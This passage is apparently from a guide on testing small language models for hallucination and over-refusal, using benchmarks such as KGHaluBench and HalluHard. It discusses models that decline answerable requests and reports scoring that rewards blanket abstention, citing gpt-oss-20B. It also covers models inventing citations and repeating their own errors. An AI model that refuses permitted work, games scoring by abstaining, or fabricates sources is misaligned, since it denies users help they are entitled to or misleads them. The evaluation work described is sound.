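If a correct answer earns one point and a refusal earns zero, model A, which is right in 57% of the answers it gives, outscores a program that refuses every question as long as the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 1.3 points. For model B, at 75%, the penalty must be below 3 points, and for MiniCPM5-2B, at 28%, below about 0.4. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the program would therefore be a better choice than MiniCPM5-2B for questions as hard as those on AA-Omniscience.

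The comparison also shows which scores give credit for abstaining. The program would have earned 6.25 points on version 4 of the Intelligence Index, slightly more than MiniCPM5-1B got from the same test.

### KGHaluBench

*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models by asking them for overviews of about 200 words on random Wikidata entries, such as people, businesses and paintings. Each request asked for three specific facts to be included. For the actor Robin Williams, these might be his occupation, place of birth and children. Each model replied to 150 requests in each of ten runs.

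A language model first picks out the replies that decline to answer. A program then compares each remaining reply with a description of the subject, giving 70% of the weight to meaning and 30% to shared words. Replies that differ too much from the description count as hallucinated, and the rest count as aligned. Only aligned replies go on to a check of the three facts.

The first three columns below follow from the paper's results, and the fourth is the share of all requested facts that the model gave correctly. The main score also includes credit for abstaining and an adjustment for question difficulty.

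| Model | Aligned | Hallucinated | Declined | Facts correct | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.8% | 30.0% | 31.2% | 18% | 28.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.8% | 58.7% | 2.5% | 19% | 19.5% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 22.2% | 21.8% | 55.9% | 11% | 29.5% |

Llama and Gemma wrote about the right subject equally often, but Gemma hallucinated almost twice as much because it hardly ever declined. Robertson and colleagues take the equal rates to mean that the models have equally broad knowledge. The rates could also be equal because Llama has broader knowledge but declined some subjects it would have identified correctly. Requiring Llama to answer the requests it declined would show which explanation is right.

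OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, somewhat larger than most models covered here, had the best main score of the three while giving the fewest correct facts. This happened because an abstention earns one point, while a reply can earn three, one per fact. A model that declined every request would score about 33% before the adjustment for difficulty. None of the five models with 8 to 32 billion parameters scored that high. Robertson and colleagues warn that abstaining too often can severely limit a model's usefulness, and name gpt-oss-20B as an example.

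The scoring also discourages a model from admitting that it doesn't know one particular fact, which is more useful than refusing the whole request. If a model describes Robin Williams correctly but says it doesn't know where he was born, the missing birthplace counts as incorrect, as a false one would, while a model that declines the whole request gets a point. Small differences between models are also uncertain, because the automatic check of whether a reply is about the right subject agreed with people only 79% of the time.

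### Other wording and other languages

Training may teach a model to abstain on one kind of question but not on others. gpt-oss-20B declined 56% of the KGHaluBench requests, but Artificial Analysis gives it a net score of −63 on AA-Omniscience, so it answered at least 63% of those questions wrongly and declined at most 37%. It declined less often on AA-Omniscience even though only that test's prompt invites abstention. However, the two tests differ in question difficulty and may have used different reasoning settings.

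A developer can test whether abstention depends on wording by asking the same 100 known and 100 unknown questions in several ways, such as with and without permission to abstain, or as part of a larger request ("Write a plaque for the house where Germaine Tailleferre was born"). If a model declines 80% of the unknown questions with permission and 15% without it, most of its abstention comes from the prompt and will disappear in any app that omits the permission.

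An over-refusal test translated into another language should count only the questions the model can answer in that language, because a small model may know a fact in English but fail to retrieve it in Indonesian. Suppose a model knows 100 facts in English but can give only 60 of them when required to answer in Indonesian. When allowed to decline, it declines 45 of the 100 Indonesian questions. Counting all 100 gives an over-refusal rate of 45%, but if 36 of the 45 are questions it can't answer in Indonesian, it has declined only 9 of the 60 it can answer, and the true rate is 15%. The main published scores don't cover this, since Artificial Analysis describes the Intelligence Index as primarily an English-language suite.

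### Long replies and conversations

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests models in longer conversations about legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and programming. Each conversation begins with one of 950 prepared questions. A second language model then writes two follow-ups, each after reading the conversation so far, so the tested model gives three replies. The tested model is instructed to cite sources for its factual claims in every reply.

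Outside programming, an automatic judge takes up to five claims from each reply, searches for the cited source and reads its full text where possible. A claim counts as hallucinated if the source can't be found or doesn't support it, as when a model cites a real paper but invents what it says. On a sample of about 120 claims, the judge's verdicts matched people's 97% of the time on whether the source was right and 88% on whether it supported the claim.

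Fan and colleagues tested commercial models and very large open ones, so their results don't show how a laptop-sized model would do. Even the best model they tested, Claude Opus 4.5, had an average hallucination rate of 60%, or 30% with web search. OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, the smallest in its family, had a rate of 85%.

In legal conversations, the hallucination rate rose from one turn to the next. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first reply reappeared later, which suggests that models build on their own mistakes. In programming, the rate fell, probably because conversations narrowed from "build X" to "fix this function". A developer can test whether a small model builds on its mistakes by putting a false answer in its first reply and checking whether it repeats the error, corrects it or declines to continue.

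Fan and colleagues also asked 350 short questions to test when models abstain. Some were about invented artworks and research papers. Others, written from the same templates, were about real but obscure ones, such as works by little-known artists in local galleries. The models abstained more often on the invented items and struggled with the real ones. The researchers suggest that an invented title is absent from the training data, while an obscure one appears just enough to prompt a guess.

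If small models behave the same way, a test made of invented names will overstate how well they abstain. That would apply to R-Tuning's questions about invented creatures and to impossible trivia questions like those Microsoft used to train phi-4. A test set should also include real, obscure people and works that the model has repeatedly failed to identify.

The short questions produced far more abstentions than the long replies did. GPT-5 mini, another commercial model, declined half of the KGHaluBench requests, yet 93% of its sampled claims about research in HalluHard were hallucinated. The requests differ in more than length. HalluHard also asks for citations, and a model can decline a whole profile more easily than one claim in the middle of an explanation.

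Long replies need their own version of the answer rate. HalluHard's hallucination rate excludes refusals that contain no checkable claim, so a model that refused most questions would be scored on the few it answered. The number of claims helps detect this. GPT-5.2's rate in legal conversations fell from 46% without reasoning to 26% with the most reasoning. The improvement didn't come from saying less, since the number of claims rose from 1,267 to 1,477.

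### Tool use

A model that abstains on trivia can still do other work. LLMBase's *openbmb Models*, which reproduces Artificial Analysis' data, lists a score of 82.5% for MiniCPM5-1B on τ²-Bench Telecom. In that test, a model resolves simulated technical-support problems by talking to the user and calling tools. The score is good evidence against blanket refusal, but it doesn't show that the model would avoid inventing details in a tool call.

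A test set needs two versions of each request, one where the assistant has to ask for missing information and one where it doesn't, just as a closed-book test needs both questions the model knows the answer to and questions it doesn't. Suppose a user tells a phone assistant to book the dentist at the usual time. If the calendar contains no earlier dentist appointments, the assistant should ask for the time, and booking 9 a.m. would be a hallucination. If the calendar shows four earlier appointments, all at 4 p.m., asking is unnecessary. When the assistant has a search tool, "I don't know" is also the wrong reply to a question it could look up.

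In programming, HalluHard checks for packages, functions and arguments that don't exist. One example is a call to read_jsonl in pandas, a Python data library that has no such function. Web search cut the share of replies with at least one invention from 32% to 16% for one large model, GPT-5.2 with reasoning, but raised it from 26% to 29% for another, Claude Opus 4.5.

### The version that users run

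Artificial Analysis lists MiniCPM5-1B at 16-bit precision, but OpenBMB also distributes smaller versions for laptops and other devices, including one that stores its parameters at 4-bit precision. Reducing precision, called quantization, slightly changes the model's score for each possible token. When the choice between answering and abstaining is close, this could turn an answer into an abstention, or an abstention into an answer. The developer should therefore run the checks on the compressed model as well as the original.

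Further fine-tuning can cause larger changes. It removed most abstentions in Jha and colleagues' medical test, and R-Tuning led to refusals of school mathematics problems. The developer needs to check for both lost abstention and over-refusal, because a test for one would miss the other.

Comparing two versions of a model takes more questions than developers may expect. If over-refusal rises from 10% to 20% on 100 known questions, the increase is only about two standard errors when the two results are treated as independent samples. With 400 questions, the same increase is about four standard errors. If both versions are tested on the same questions, the developer can also read those where the decision changed and see whether the new model is declining questions about obscure composers or easy ones, such as the capital of Japan.
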